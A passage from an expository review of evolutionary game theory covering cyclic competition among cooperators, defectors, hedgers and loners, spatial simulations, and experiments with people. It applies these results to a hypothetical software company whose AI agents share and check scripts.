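| 100 | 62 | 6 |
| 500 | 310 | 28 |

Wide swings take longer than small ones, so the true number of turns is somewhat lower. The time until a strategy dies out also varies a lot between populations. Reichenbach and colleagues' formula implies that about one in six populations still has all three strategies after N units of time.

According to *Extinction in neutrally stable stochastic Lotka-Volterra models* (2010), the time to extinction grows exponentially with population size N if the balance point is stable, but only logarithmically if it is unstable. Neutral orbits fall between these two cases. For the unstable case, where the swings grow, Szolnoki and colleagues instead give a time proportional to N. Topaz's simulations fit the logarithm much better. The median time to the first loss was 28 units with 1,000 agents and 66 with 100,000, so a population a hundred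 times as large lasted little more than twice as long.

In those simulations, disruption usually came back only once or twice before a single strategy took over for good. Topaz then let agents occasionally adopt a random strategy instead of copying. With 1,000 agents, disruptors returned to a majority about every 14 units of time if one update in 100 was random, every 92 if one in 10,000 was, and every 519 if one in 100,000 was.

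Among the software company's twenty agents, a neutral or unstable cycle would probably stop after a turn or two. Having a few hundred agents would make little difference if the swings grow. The cycle would continue only if new versions of agents kept bringing back whichever strategy had disappeared, and its pace would depend largely on how often they did so.

An observer cannot tell from recurring swings whether a population is above or below the mutation threshold. In Mobilia's simulations with a few hundred agents, the mix of strategies swung irregularly in both cases. The difference appeared only when he averaged hundreds of runs that began with the same mix. Each strategy's average share kept oscillating below the threshold, but flattened towards a third above it because the runs drifted out of step. A company with one population of agents has only one run to look at, so it cannot average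 across runs in this way.

### Why a subsidy can help a different strategy

A simple model with constant rates shows what happens when someone strengthens one strategy in a loop. Let h be the rate at which hedgers displace defectors, d the rate at which defectors displace cooperators, and k the rate at which cooperators displace hedgers. With C, D and H as the three shares again,

rate of change of C = C(kH − dD)

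rate of change of D = D(dC − hH)

rate of change of H = H(hD − kC)

All three rates of change are zero when

C = h/(h + d + k), D = k/(h + d + k), H = d/(h + d + k).

At the fixed point, each strategy's share is proportional to the rate at which its prey displaces its predator. The cooperators' share, for example, depends on how fast hedgers displace defectors. The orbits around this point are neutral, so each share ends a complete turn where it began. The expression in brackets must therefore average zero over the turn, which means the average shares equal those at the fixed point.

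The table shows the effect of doubling one of the three rates when they all start equal. The last column gives the number of cooperative acts at the balance point, where hedgers cooperate with everyone except defectors.

| Rate doubled | Cooperators | Defectors | Hedgers | Cooperative acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56% |
| Hedgers displace defectors | 50% | 25% | 25% | 69% |
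| Defectors displace cooperators | 25% | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| Cooperators displace hedgers | 25% | 50% | 25% | 38% |

Strengthening a strategy benefits its predator. Stronger hedgers leave fewer defectors to prey on cooperators, who then multiply and displace the hedgers. Stronger defectors reduce the number of cooperators, which prey on hedgers, so hedgers gain. Helping cooperators displace hedgers is the worst choice for cooperation, because it doubles the ratio of defectors to each of the other strategies.

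The balance point of the real hedger game moves in a similar way, although the game's rates are not constant. When cooperators give up more payoff, defection is more tempting, and the balance point has more hedgers and fewer defectors.

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023), in *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*, found the same effect in simulations of a group game on a grid. Punishers (cooperators who also punish) displaced defectors, ordinary cooperators displaced punishers, and defectors displaced ordinary cooperators. Lowering the return on contributions to the common pool made defection more profitable, but the punishers' share rose instead.

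A developer who pays for part of each check to encourage checking could therefore see no increase in the share of agents that check, because the hedgers' share at the balance point does not depend on the hedging cost. The benefit would go to agents that trust everyone, and cooperation would still rise. The indirect effects in the table hold only while every strategy still displaces the strategy it beats, so they do not apply if the developer pays the whole hedging cost.

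### The law of the weakest

In a finite population without mutation, the constant-rate model eventually leaves only one strategy. Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues (2008) found in *Zero-one survival behavior of cyclically competing species* that in populations of more than about 100, the strategy that displaces its prey at the lowest rate is the most likely to survive. Under this "law of the weakest", that strategy's chance of survival approaches certainty as the population grows.

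A weak strategy leaves its prey common, and the prey keeps the weak strategy's predator rare, so the predator usually dies out first. After that, nothing can displace the weak strategy, and it slowly displaces its prey.

Suppose a subsidy lets hedgers displace defectors twice as fast as the other two strategies displace the strategies they beat. Cooperators and defectors are then tied for weakest. *Survival behavior in the cyclic Lotka-Volterra model* (West, Mobilia and Rucklidge, 2017) explains that in such a case the strongest strategy almost certainly dies out of a very large population, and each of the others survives with a chance of one half. Under the law, then, the subsidy that gave cooperators the largest average share ends in either full cooperation or full defection, with equal odds. If defectors are twice as fast instead, they die out, and everyone who remains cooperates.

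In populations below about twenty agents, the strategy that beats the strongest one is instead the most likely to survive, which Berr and colleagues call the law of stay-out. With only three agents, one of each strategy, a strategy's chance of survival exactly equals its share at the balance point, so doubling the hedgers' rate gives cooperators a chance of one half and defectors and hedgers a quarter each. Results are mixed between 20 and 100 agents. A company that tested a subsidy on a dozen agents could therefore see a different strategy win when it moved to a thousand.

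Neither law carries over to longer loops. *Stochastic evolution of four species in cyclic competition* (2012) proposes a broader rule, that the strategy least likely to survive is the prey of the weakest strategy's prey. In a three-strategy loop this is the weakest strategy's predator, as the original law requires, while in a four-strategy loop it is the strategy opposite the weakest, which is neither its predator nor its prey. The broader rule becomes unreliable when the rates are nearly balanced.

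### When other strategies can arise

Limiting a model to three strategies can make cooperation look easier than it is. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, point out that unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat players both cooperate with their own kind, so two of the three strategies in the usual model are cooperative. The same is true of cooperators and hedgers. If twenty agents copied each other regardless of payoffs, they would all be cooperators or all be hedgers two thirds of the time. The earlier example with a hedging cost of 0.1 produced 63% cooperation, slightly less than that.

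García and Traulsen used eight strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each defined by three binary digits that give its move in the first round, after its partner cooperates, and after its partner defects. With 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, tit-for-tat is 001 and unconditional defection is 111. When any strategy could mutate into any other, tit-for-tat was by far the most common over a wide range of selection strengths, and unconditional defection led only when selection was very strong.

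García and Traulsen then allowed only one digit of a strategy's code to change at a time. Unconditional defection overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower strength of selection, and cooperation fell substantially. A defector now needed two mutations to become a tit-for-tat player, and the strategy in between had to survive until the second occurred. A tit-for-tat player still needed only one mutation to become an unconditional cooperator. The result also depended on which code each strategy had. When they swapped the codes of two strategies, a strategy that defects once and then always cooperates became the most common under strong selection.

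Suppose that, among the twenty agents of the running example, defectors turn into hedgers a tenth as often and every other mutation stays equally likely. The payoffs and the order of the cycle do not change, but the agents now spend about 85% of their time as defectors instead of 37%, and cooperation falls from 63% to about 15%. A process that rewrites prompts could easily have such a bias, since deleting an instruction to check is easier than inventing one.

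García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, removed the limit on strategies and showed that none can resist every possible sequence of mutants when games are likely to continue for many rounds. For every Nash equilibrium, there is a mutant that does equally well against the established strategy, spreads by luck, and then lets in another mutant that could not have invaded alone. They call this an indirect invasion. One example is the route from tit-for-tat through unconditional cooperators to defectors.

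More sophisticated agents would not escape this problem, because the result holds for strategies of any complexity. García and van Veelen argue that how agents explore new strategies affects the level of cooperation more than their cognitive abilities do. In one early study they discuss, cooperation emerged among defectors, but the study ran for at most 1,000 generations, too few to show whether cooperation would later collapse.

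An equally successful mutant can be hard to notice. Suppose all the agents in the software company inspect each other's scripts and respond in kind. Then one agent's prompt is rewritten without the instruction for handling careless work. The new agent still inspects every script and puts the same effort into it. As long as nobody is careless, it behaves exactly like the others and gets the same score, so selection doesn't stop it from spreading.

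## Simulations in which agents meet only their neighbours

With the payoffs that Guo and colleagues used, only defectors survive when any agent can meet any other. But in their simulations, where each agent had only four partners, cooperators, defectors and hedgers all survived with the same payoffs.

### Hedgers on a square grid

The agents stood on a square grid with 200 to 1,500 agents per side, so the smallest population was 40,000. The grid wrapped around at its edges, so every agent had four neighbours, to the north, south, east and west. Each agent played with all four and added up its payoffs. It then picked one neighbour at random and used the Fermi rule to decide whether to copy that neighbour's strategy. The noise K in that rule, which equals 1/β, was 0.1, so agents almost never copied a neighbour that earned a full point less. Guo and colleagues also included loners, with a payoff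 σ of 0.3. They varied the temptation b from 1 to 2 and the hedging cost α from 0 to 0.4, and ran each simulation for 50,000 steps.

Four combinations of strategies survived. When the temptation b was only slightly above 1, cooperators and defectors shared the grid, and both hedgers and loners died out. At higher temptations, the outcome depended mainly on the hedging cost α. Hedgers survived and loners died out at α = 0.05, while the reverse happened at α = 0.4. At α = 0.22, loners survived at lower temptations and hedgers at higher ones. All four strategies survived together only in a narrow band of intermediate hedging costs.

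To check whether the strategies in these mixtures replaced one another in a loop, Guo and colleagues measured how many agents switched between each pair of strategies in a step, once the early changes were over. At b = 1.5 and a low hedging cost, cooperators turned into defectors, defectors into hedgers and hedgers into cooperators, all at the same net rate. The main evidence for a loop is that all three net flows were above zero and went the same way round. The equal rates are weaker evidence, because if average shares are steady and each strategy gains from only one other, its gains have to match its losses.

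At high hedging costs, loners took the place of hedgers in the loop, and the flows were again equal. In a narrow range of costs in between, both loops operated at once. Hedgers replaced some loners as well as defectors, and loners offset this loss by replacing defectors faster.

One run tested the harshest dilemma, with b = 2 and α = 0.32, on a 500 × 500 grid of agents. It began with a large cluster of cooperators in direct contact with defectors, and two small clusters of cooperators, one protected by a thin layer of hedgers and the other by a thin layer of loners. Defectors quickly invaded the large cluster. The small clusters turned into mixtures of cooperators, defectors and either hedgers or loners, and these mixtures spread in ripples until they covered the grid.

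### Why fixed neighbours rescue the hedger

On a grid, cooperators and hedgers can face different mixes of partners, so the hedger's extra cost no longer determines which of them earns more. The table shows agents' total earnings from their four neighbours where two strategies meet, with α = 0.05 and b = 1.5.

| Where they meet | Payoffs | Who advances |
|---|---|---|
| Straight border between hedgers and defectors | Hedger 2.8, defector 0 | Hedgers |
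| Straight border between cooperators and hedgers | Cooperator 4, hedger 3.8 | Cooperators |
| Straight border between cooperators and defectors | Cooperator 3, defector 1.5 | Cooperators |
| One defector surrounded by cooperators | Cooperator 3, defector 6 | Defectors |

Cooperators can hold a straight border against defectors, because each cooperator on the border has three cooperators among its four partners. But borders rarely stay straight, and at a ragged edge a defector that touches two cooperators earns 3, while a cooperator that touches two defectors earns 2. Szabó and Hauert describe clusters of cooperators expanding along straight edges and losing ground at corners and irregular edges.

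Hedgers don't have this weakness, because a defector earns nothing from them however many it meets. A single defector among hedgers therefore earns 0 and soon copies one of its neighbours. By refusing to cooperate, hedgers also lower the payoffs of the defectors that compare their payoffs with the hedgers', so cooperators elsewhere no longer share equally in the benefit.

The grid also makes it much easier for hedgers to return. With α = 0.05 in a well-mixed population of defectors, hedgers must make up more than 5% of the population (2,000 of 40,000 agents) before they outscore the defectors. On the grid, two adjacent hedgers are enough. Each earns 0.95 from the other and loses 0.15 on its three defecting neighbours, for a total of 0.8, while the defectors around them earn 0. Two adjacent cooperators would earn 1 each, but the defectors beside them would earn 1.5.

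These payoffs explain how a thin layer of hedgers could save a small cluster of cooperators in the run at b = 2. A hedger in the layer touches two other hedgers, a cooperator behind it and a defector in front, and earns 1.72. The defector in front earns 0 and copies the hedger, so the layer moves outwards. The cooperators behind earn 4, so the hedgers next to them copy them, and the cooperators spread outwards behind the layer into the defectors' territory. Where the cooperators break through the layer, defectors invade them, and the three strategies begin to replace each other in a cycle.

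A second effect keeps the cycle going. In a well-mixed population, a large swing reduces the hedgers everywhere at once. On a grid, Szolnoki and colleagues point out, a strategy will not necessarily meet the one that displaces it. Hedgers may disappear from one area while spreading in another, then later return to the first. Szabó and Hauert saw this in their grid simulations with loners. Each site passed through the cycle, but distant sites were out of step, so the overall shares stayed nearly constant.

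A formula gives a rough measure of what fixed neighbours change. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) uses a method by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak that keeps the replicator equation but adjusts the payoffs. The adjustment depends on how agents replace each other. In death-birth updating, a randomly chosen agent leaves and its neighbours compete to fill its place with a copy of themselves. Let a(i, j) be the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, and k the number of neighbours. The method then adds to a(i, j)

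[(k + 1)a(i, i) + a(i, j) − a(j, i) − (k + 1)a(j, j)] / [(k + 1)(k − 2)].

The payoffs that each strategy earns against itself carry the most weight, because copies tend to end up next to each other. For the hedger game with four neighbours, the adjusted payoffs give

π(hedger) − π(cooperator) = bD/10 − 1.6α,

where D is again the share of defectors. In a well-mixed population, the difference is −α whatever D is. The new term arises because a cooperator gives b to a neighbouring defector that competes with it for the same places. Hedgers now earn more than cooperators once defectors exceed 16α/b of the population, or 16% if b = 2 and α = 0.02. With those values, the adjusted equation also has a stable balance of about 59% cooperators, 16% defectors and 25% hedgers.

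This method assumes weak selection. According to *Replicator equation on networks with degree regular communities* (2018), it is accurate for very large networks where an agent's neighbours are rarely neighbours of each other. Guo and colleagues used strong selection and a different copying rule, so the formula shows why hedgers can recover but does not predict their shares on the grid.

The copying rule also affects how well cooperators can protect themselves. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) describes earlier work in which a rectangular block of cooperators, at least three wide and three long, can resist invasion even at temptations between 5/3 and 8/3 if agents always copy their best-scoring neighbour, without noise. The large cluster that eroded at b = 2, a temptation within this range, was much bigger than three by three, but its members copied with some noise.

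Cooperators can survive on a grid without being common. In the version with loners, Szabó and Hauert found that the average payoff was higher than a loner's but far below what a population of cooperators would earn. Raising the temptation to defect reduced the share of defectors and increased that of loners, another case in which strengthening one strategy benefits the strategy that displaces it. But *Phase transitions and volunteering in spatial public goods games* reports that adding loners allows substantial cooperation in group games where defectors would otherwise dominate.

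### A cycle "without spatial structure"

Guo and colleagues also write that hedgers can sustain oscillations "without spatial structure", while loners cannot. This is consistent with the proof that hedgers die out when everyone can meet everyone, because the claim is based on pair approximation, a method that leaves out the grid's layout but keeps the fixed neighbours.

Besides the share of each strategy, pair approximation tracks how often each pair of strategies occurs side by side. Hedgers could then make up 25% of the population but 60% of a hedger's neighbours. To keep the number of equations manageable, it assumes that an agent's neighbours are independent of each other once the agent's own strategy is known. The probability of finding strategies X, Y and Z in a row is then

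p(X, Y, Z) = p(X, Y) × p(Y, Z) / p(Y).

With b = 2 and α = 0.02, these equations produced a lasting cycle of cooperators, defectors and hedgers. With α = 0.32, all four strategies cycled. With α = 0.4, hedgers died out and the other three settled at constant shares. The first two results show that lasting partnerships between neighbours can be enough to sustain a hedger cycle, but not that the cycle would survive if partners changed at random in every encounter.

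The contrast with loners is doubtful because the result for α = 0.4 conflicts with Szabó and Hauert's, which direct simulations support. They applied pair approximation to cooperators, defectors and loners with the same noise, loner payoff and number of neighbours, and found lasting oscillations once b exceeded about 1.47. Above about 1.85, the swings grew so large that any strategy could die out in a finite population. They also simulated the game on a random regular graph, a network in which every agent has the same number of links to randomly chosen agents. There, oscillations began at b = 1.485, close to the predicted 1.47.

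Pair approximation also predicts behaviour on the grid poorly, because it uses only the number of neighbours and so cannot distinguish a square grid from a random regular graph with four links per agent. When Szabó and Hauert simulated both at b = 1.5, the strategies' shares became steady on the grid but kept cycling on the random graph. The grid simulations are therefore the stronger evidence that hedgers can preserve cooperation among neighbours.

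### What shortcuts and movement do to the cycle

A modest number of long-range links can synchronise the local cycles. Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák tested this in *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks* using the plain game, in which the winner replaces the loser. They rewired some of a square grid's links to random agents, keeping four links per agent. On the intact grid, each strategy held a third of the population. Once more than 6.7% of the links were random, the whole population began to swing from one strategy to the next. *Phase transitions for rock-scissors-paper game on different networks* found nearly the same threshold, about 6.8%, for several two-dimensional grids, regardless of how many neighbours each agent had.

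Permanent shortcuts made the swings extreme in these very large populations but did not end the cycle. In a second set of simulations, Szabó and colleagues tested temporary shortcuts by keeping the grid but sometimes replacing a neighbour with a random agent for a single contest. If this happened in more than 2% of contests, the population began to swing as a whole. Above 17%, the swings grew until only one strategy remained, which ended the cycle.

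The software company could exceed that limit without noticing, for example if a scheduler usually paired the same agents but sent every fifth job to a random agent. The company also has far fewer agents than these models require. Szabó and colleagues report that grids with fewer than ten agents along a side always ended with a single strategy, even without shortcuts.

The random networks in Szabó and Hauert's simulations had the same effect on a game with payoffs. Above a temptation of about b = 1.82, growing swings eventually wiped out one strategy after another. Near that limit, at b = 1.8, about 87% of runs with a million agents ended with only loners and 13% with only defectors. On the square grid, all three strategies had survived at such values of b.

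Szolnoki and colleagues describe a model in which an agent that loses a contest either adopts the winner's strategy or replaces its link to the winner with a new one. As rewiring became more likely, the strategies' shares went from steady to oscillating, and then some strategies died out. At the highest rewiring rates, the shares were steady again. A little rewiring can therefore be worse for the cycle than none, though a lot may not be.

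Movement mixes a population too. In *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2007), neighbours could swap places or move into empty sites. Winners removed losers, leaving empty sites for others to reproduce into. In a well-mixed population, this kind of cycle produces growing swings in the strategies' shares. With little movement, however, all three strategies survived in rotating spiral patterns. The width of the spirals grew with the square root of mobility. When the spirals no longer fitted on the grid, two strategies died out, and each of the three was equally likely to be the survivor.

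Reichenbach and colleagues defined mobility as 2ε/N, where ε is the rate of movement and N the number of sites. With removal and reproduction both at rate 1, the cycle failed above a mobility of about 0.00045. On a grid with 40,000 sites, that limit is a movement rate of 9, so agents could move several times for every contest. With 400 sites, the limit falls to 0.09. The cycle therefore persists only with much less movement in a small population, where the threshold is also less sharp.

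Movement does not have to mix a population if agents choose where to go. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, a 2026 study of agents on a ring, cooperators' positions were almost independent of one another when agents moved at random. When only the cooperators learned how to move, they formed dense clusters around the places with the most resources. When defectors also learned, at the same speed, the clusters were about a third as strong. Cooperators that learned four times as fast as defectors formed bands that travelled around the ring in all ten training runs.

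In the grid models with payoffs, agents play with and copy only their neighbours. The software company compares all twenty agents and may put a copy of the best one anywhere. If it places new copies at random, hedgers will not cluster together, and they will face the same mix of partners as cooperators do. Fixed partnerships alone would then not provide the protection they provide on a grid.

### When agents can solve the problem alone

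Loners protect cooperators by opting out of the game, but other solitary strategies can be more attractive. *Hinderance of cooperation by individual solutions* (Takesue, 2025) studied agents that solve a problem for themselves without helping anyone else. In the software company, such an agent would write its own data-cleaning script instead of relying on a colleague's.

Two cooperators in this game share the work, so each receives a benefit b and bears a cost c. A cooperator with any other partner bears a cost of 2c. A defector receives b from a cooperator and nothing from anyone else. An agent with an individual solution always receives b and bears a cost between c and 2c. Its partner gets no fixed payoff, unlike a loner's partner. In a well-mixed population, the only stable outcome is for everyone to use the individual solution.

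On a grid of 120 by 120 agents, defectors displaced cooperators, individual solvers displaced defectors, and cooperators displaced individual solvers. This cycle kept cooperators in the population, but with b = 1.9 and c = 1 they never exceeded 23% of it. Their share peaked when the individual solution reduced its user's payoff by an intermediate amount. When the reduction was small, nearly everyone used the individual solution.

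Takesue also tried a more flexible payoff table, and some settings led to full cooperation on the grid without needing a cycle. Individual solvers first suppressed the defectors, and compact clusters of cooperators then took over. Although mutation can restart a stalled cycle, in many of these cases it reduced cooperation from 100% to zero, even at rates between one in 100 million and one in 10,000. A few mutant defectors inside the clusters stopped the clusters from expanding, and individual solvers, who earned more than defectors, spread instead.

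The level of cooperation alone is not enough to tell whether a cycle sustains it. *Evolution of cooperation in a three-strategy game combining snowdrift and stag hunt* (2024) examined a related game with the cost of the individual solution set at 1.52 and at 1.76. Cooperation was similar at both costs, but the patterns on the grid differed, and the clear cycle appeared at 1.76.

### Recent models of conditional cooperation

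Some recent models get cooperation from conditional strategies without a grid, but they let agents learn about their partners without giving up any payoff. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) models agents that inherit a degree of concern for their partner's payoff and know their partner's degree of concern. Each agent plays the best response given its own preferences, while selection acts on the actual payoffs. Some agents become conditional cooperators, who cooperate with altruists and defect against the selfish, and cooperation can evolve even in a well-mixed population.

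This route depends on the payoffs as well as on free information. Under Salahshour and Couzin's definitions, conditional cooperators can exist only if T − R is smaller than P − S, meaning that an agent gains less by exploiting a cooperator than it loses by being exploited. In the donation game, both differences equal c, so conditional cooperators cannot exist. In the simplified hedger game, P − S is zero, and the condition fails by a wider margin.

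A conditional strategy can also support cooperation without any cycle. Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026), in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, simulated 250 groups that formed at random in each generation. Agents using one strategy matched others' contributions up to about half the maximum, then contributed less as others contributed more. In groups of twelve whose returns rose steeply around a threshold, about 56% of agents used this strategy and 23% cooperated unconditionally. Overall cooperation was 56%, although every population started with only defectors.

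Unconditional cooperators and partial exploiters formed a stable mixture. When the others in a group are all partial exploiters, one unconditional cooperator can lift the group over the threshold, and the extra return exceeds what it contributes. Cooperators therefore do well when they are rare, and do not need a third strategy to displace the exploiters first. This mixture depended on group size. In groups of sixteen, defectors became the most common type and cooperation fell to about 5%.

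*Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2025) presents the recent model most similar to the hedger model. It also attaches a cost to conditional behaviour, but the information agents act on is unreliable. Before they play the donation game, agents can signal an intention to cooperate. The signal is free and can be false. Each of the eight strategies specifies whether to signal, how to treat partners that signal and how to treat silent ones. Six of them carry a reasoning cost γ. The exceptions are always signalling and cooperating, and staying silent and defecting.

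The strategy most like a hedger signals and cooperates only with others that signal. In well-mixed populations, defectors generally prevailed. Song and colleagues then used a grid of 200 by 200 agents with strong selection and a mutation rate of one in 100,000. They scaled the payoffs so that mutual cooperation paid 1, and measured the strength of the dilemma by r = c/(B − c). At r = 0.2, where the benefit is six times the cost, cooperation did not simply fall as conditional behaviour became more expensive:

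| Reasoning cost γ | What happened on the grid |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | Seven strategies coexisted, with fairly high cooperation |
| 0.1 | Agents that signalled and then defected kept cooperation low |
| 0.18 | Unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and silent defectors formed a loop, and cooperation was high |
| Above 0.25 | Cooperation collapsed |

A loop also formed at γ = 0.1, but it worked against cooperation. Conditional cooperators displaced silent defectors, false signallers displaced conditional cooperators, and silent defectors displaced false signallers because they avoided the reasoning cost. Raising the cost to 0.18 made deception unprofitable, and the more cooperative loop replaced this one. In a weak dilemma, with a benefit 51 times the cost, a different loop of four strategies supported cooperation. One of the four never signals, defects against agents that signal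 and cooperates with silent ones. An earlier version of the model left this strategy out and produced high cooperation in a much smaller range of conditions.

With all eight strategies, cooperation was high only up to about r = 0.3, which means the benefit had to be at least 4.3 times the cost. In the running example, B = 3 and c = 1, so r = 0.5. At those payoffs, if agents in the software company had to rely on each other's promises instead of inspecting scripts, even a grid of 40,000 of them would probably end up mostly defecting.

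## Experiments with people and bacteria

Experiments with people and bacteria can show whether rock-paper-scissors cycles occur outside simulations, in which agents copy each other by a rule that the modeller chose. The main experiment with people used loners instead of hedgers and tested a theory from *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002).

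### Why contributing pays in small groups

A public goods game extends the donation game to groups. Players can contribute to a common pool, the organiser multiplies the pool by a factor r, and every player gets an equal share whether or not they contributed. In the optional version, N agents picked at random from a large population are invited to play. Loners decline and get the fixed payoff σ. Cooperators join and contribute 1 each, while defectors join and contribute nothing. If only one agent joins, it has to act as a loner. Everyone is anonymous and commits to a strategy before the groups form, so nobody can reward or punish anyone.

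In a group of S players, a contributor gets back r/S of every unit it puts in. With r = 3.6, the value in the later experiment, each euro contributed returns the following amount to the contributor:

| Players who join | Returned per €1 contributed |
|---|---|
| 6 | €0.60 |
| 5 | €0.72 |
| 4 | €0.90 |
| 3 | €1.20 |
| 2 | €1.80 |

When nearly everyone joins, contributing loses money and defectors spread. Joining then becomes less profitable than staying out, so loners spread. But loners make the groups smaller, and in a group of three or fewer, contributors get back more than they put in. *Volunteering in Public Goods games* (Hauert, 2005) gives the general condition that cooperators return when the typical group has fewer than r members.

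A defector still earns more than the cooperators in its own group, however small the group is. But cooperators can earn more on average across all groups, because a cooperator's group always has at least one contributor, the cooperator itself. If all groups have three members and half of all players contribute €1, cooperators earn €1.40 on average and defectors €1.20. Hauert and colleagues recognise this as Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

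The smallest possible group has two members, so a player can profit from its own contribution only if r is more than 2. Below that value, Hauert and colleagues found long periods of loners with brief bursts of cooperation. Above it, the replicator equation has an equilibrium surrounded by neutral orbits. Under other update rules, the swings continued when 5,000 simulated agents each copied a randomly chosen agent whenever that agent earned more, but died down to a steady mix when agents switched to whatever strategy was currently best.

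### Cooperation without a gain

The cycle preserves cooperation but leaves the average agent no better off than a loner. Under the replicator equation, each strategy's share of the population returns to its starting value after a full cycle, so its average payoff over the cycle must equal the population's. Loners always earn σ, so the population, cooperators and defectors all average σ too.

As long as loners remain in the cycle, raising the multiplier r changes how common each strategy is but leaves the average payoff at σ. Hauert and colleagues conclude that in the long run agents do no better than if the public goods game had never existed, and on a grid with a low multiplier agents did even worse. Still, the option to stay out prevents the outcome of the compulsory game, where everyone defects and earns nothing.

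In the software company, σ might be what an agent achieves by writing all its own scripts. A loner cycle would keep some agents sharing tested scripts, but on average the company would get no more from its agents than if they all worked alone. This result depends on the loner's fixed payoff, so it does not apply to hedgers, who earn more when more of their partners cooperate. At the balance point of the hedger's donation game with a hedging cost of 0.1, all three strategies earned 1.7 out of a possible 2, although the population did not stay there.

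### Twenty groups of students

Semmann's doctoral thesis, *Human Cooperative Behavior* (2003), describes the test of this theory. Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski recruited 280 students at three German universities and divided them into twenty groups of fourteen. The students sat between partitions, made their choices with silent switches and didn't know how many rounds they would play. Each student began with €10.

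In every round, a computer picked six of the fourteen students. Each of the six either took a fixed €1.25 as a loner or joined the public goods game. Those who joined then contributed €1.25 or nothing, without knowing how many others had joined. The computer multiplied the pool by 3.6, divided it equally among those who had joined, and showed all fourteen the decisions and payoffs.

For the first seven of the 57 rounds, the experimenters showed students made-up decisions to control what they believed about the other players. In eight groups most of the displayed players were cooperators, in six groups most were defectors, and in six groups most were loners. Each possible choice appeared at least once per round, so that students could always find their own decision on the screen and would not become suspicious.

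In round eight, the students' real decisions followed the predicted order. Loners were most common after a display full of defectors, cooperators after one full of loners, and defectors after one full of cooperators. The result was statistically significant across the twenty groups (p < 0.004).

The display was genuine for the remaining 50 rounds. Semmann counted how often the most common strategy in a group changed from one round to the next, and in which direction. Changes in the predicted direction were significantly more frequent than changes in the opposite direction (p < 0.001). The random selection of players cannot explain this difference. The computer picked six new players every round, so the most common strategy would sometimes have changed even if no student ever changed their mind, but random picks don't favour either direction.

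Semmann also lined up the groups at the round in which a given strategy peaked and averaged the next nine rounds. After a peak in loners, cooperators became the most common type, then defectors, then loners again. The order in which the other two strategies rose is better evidence of a cycle than the decline of the first, since a strategy almost has to decline after its peak.

The shares and payoffs can be compared with the theory's balance point:

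| | Predicted share | Share in the last 30 rounds | Predicted payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loners | 42% | 32% | €1.25 | €1.25 |
| Cooperators | 22% | 30% | €1.25 | €1.32 |
| Defectors | 36% | 38% | €1.25 | €1.46 |

Students stayed out less often than predicted, and those who joined contributed 43% of the time instead of the predicted 38%. Defectors earned significantly more than the loner's payoff, while the cooperators' small advantage over it could be due to chance. Semmann suggests that defectors did well because they made up a smaller share of the players than the theory predicts. If students had copied whatever paid best, more of them should have defected until this advantage disappeared.

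Still, the prediction about payoffs was close. These shares and payoffs imply an average of about €1.35 per decision, compared with the loner's €1.25. Six players who all contributed would have earned €3.25 each, so the students gained only about a twentieth of what full cooperation could have added to the loner's payoff.

The experiment is stronger evidence for the direction of the cycle than for its persistence. A student picked by the computer could choose any of the three options, so no option could die out for good. Each student also made only about 24 decisions, including those in the staged rounds. The average shares were nearly the same in rounds 21 to 35 as in rounds 36 to 50, which could mean that the swings had shrunk or that the groups were at different points in the cycle.

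All twenty groups had the option to stay out, so the experiment does not directly measure how much that option increased cooperation. Semmann compares the result with earlier public goods experiments, in which contributions usually fell to almost zero when people had to take part.

### People playing rock-paper-scissors

Other experiments leave out the social dilemma and have people play rock-paper-scissors itself, which makes the payoffs easier to vary. A loss pays 0, a tie pays 1 and a win pays a. Compared with a tie, the winner gains a − 1 and the loser loses 1. As in Mobilia's version of the game, the swings should therefore grow if a is less than 2 and die down if a is greater than 2.

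Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, had 360 students play 300 rounds in groups of six. In each round, a computer paired them at random, and each player learned only the result of their own game. Twelve groups played at each of five values of a: 1.1, 2, 4, 9 and 100. To detect cycles, Wang and colleagues plotted each group's mix of choices as a point in a triangle and measured how far it rotated around the centre.

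On average, groups cycled in the expected direction at all five values of a, from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper to slightly too much scissors. A full cycle took about 32 rounds at a = 1.1 and 56 at a = 100, but the relation between payoff and speed was not statistically significant. The cycles didn't fade, and they were slightly faster in the second half of the game.

The players could not have been copying successful strangers, because the only other payoff they saw was their current opponent's. Wang and colleagues found that players who had won tended to repeat their choice, while those who had lost tended, when a was 2 or more, to switch to the choice that would have beaten their opponent. A model based on how often players stayed or switched after a win, a tie or a loss predicted cycling speeds close to the real ones, while a model that used only each player's previous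 choice predicted almost no cycling. A population can therefore cycle even if its members react only to their own results.

Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015) measured the size of the deviations in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*. Their 360 students played 100 rounds in groups of twelve, and each student's choice was scored against those of the other eleven. The payoff a was 1.1, 2 or 4. After each round, half the groups saw how many players had made each choice, and the other half saw their group's average payoff.

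For each round, Hoffman and colleagues counted how many players would have had to switch to produce an even split of four rock, four paper and four scissors. If everyone chose at random, a group would average about 1.9, and 95% of groups would fall between 1.7 and 2.1. At a = 1.1, nine of ten groups were above this range. Of the 20 groups at a = 2 and a = 4, 19 were inside it and one was below. This fits the theory, which predicts larger swings when winning pays little more than a tie.

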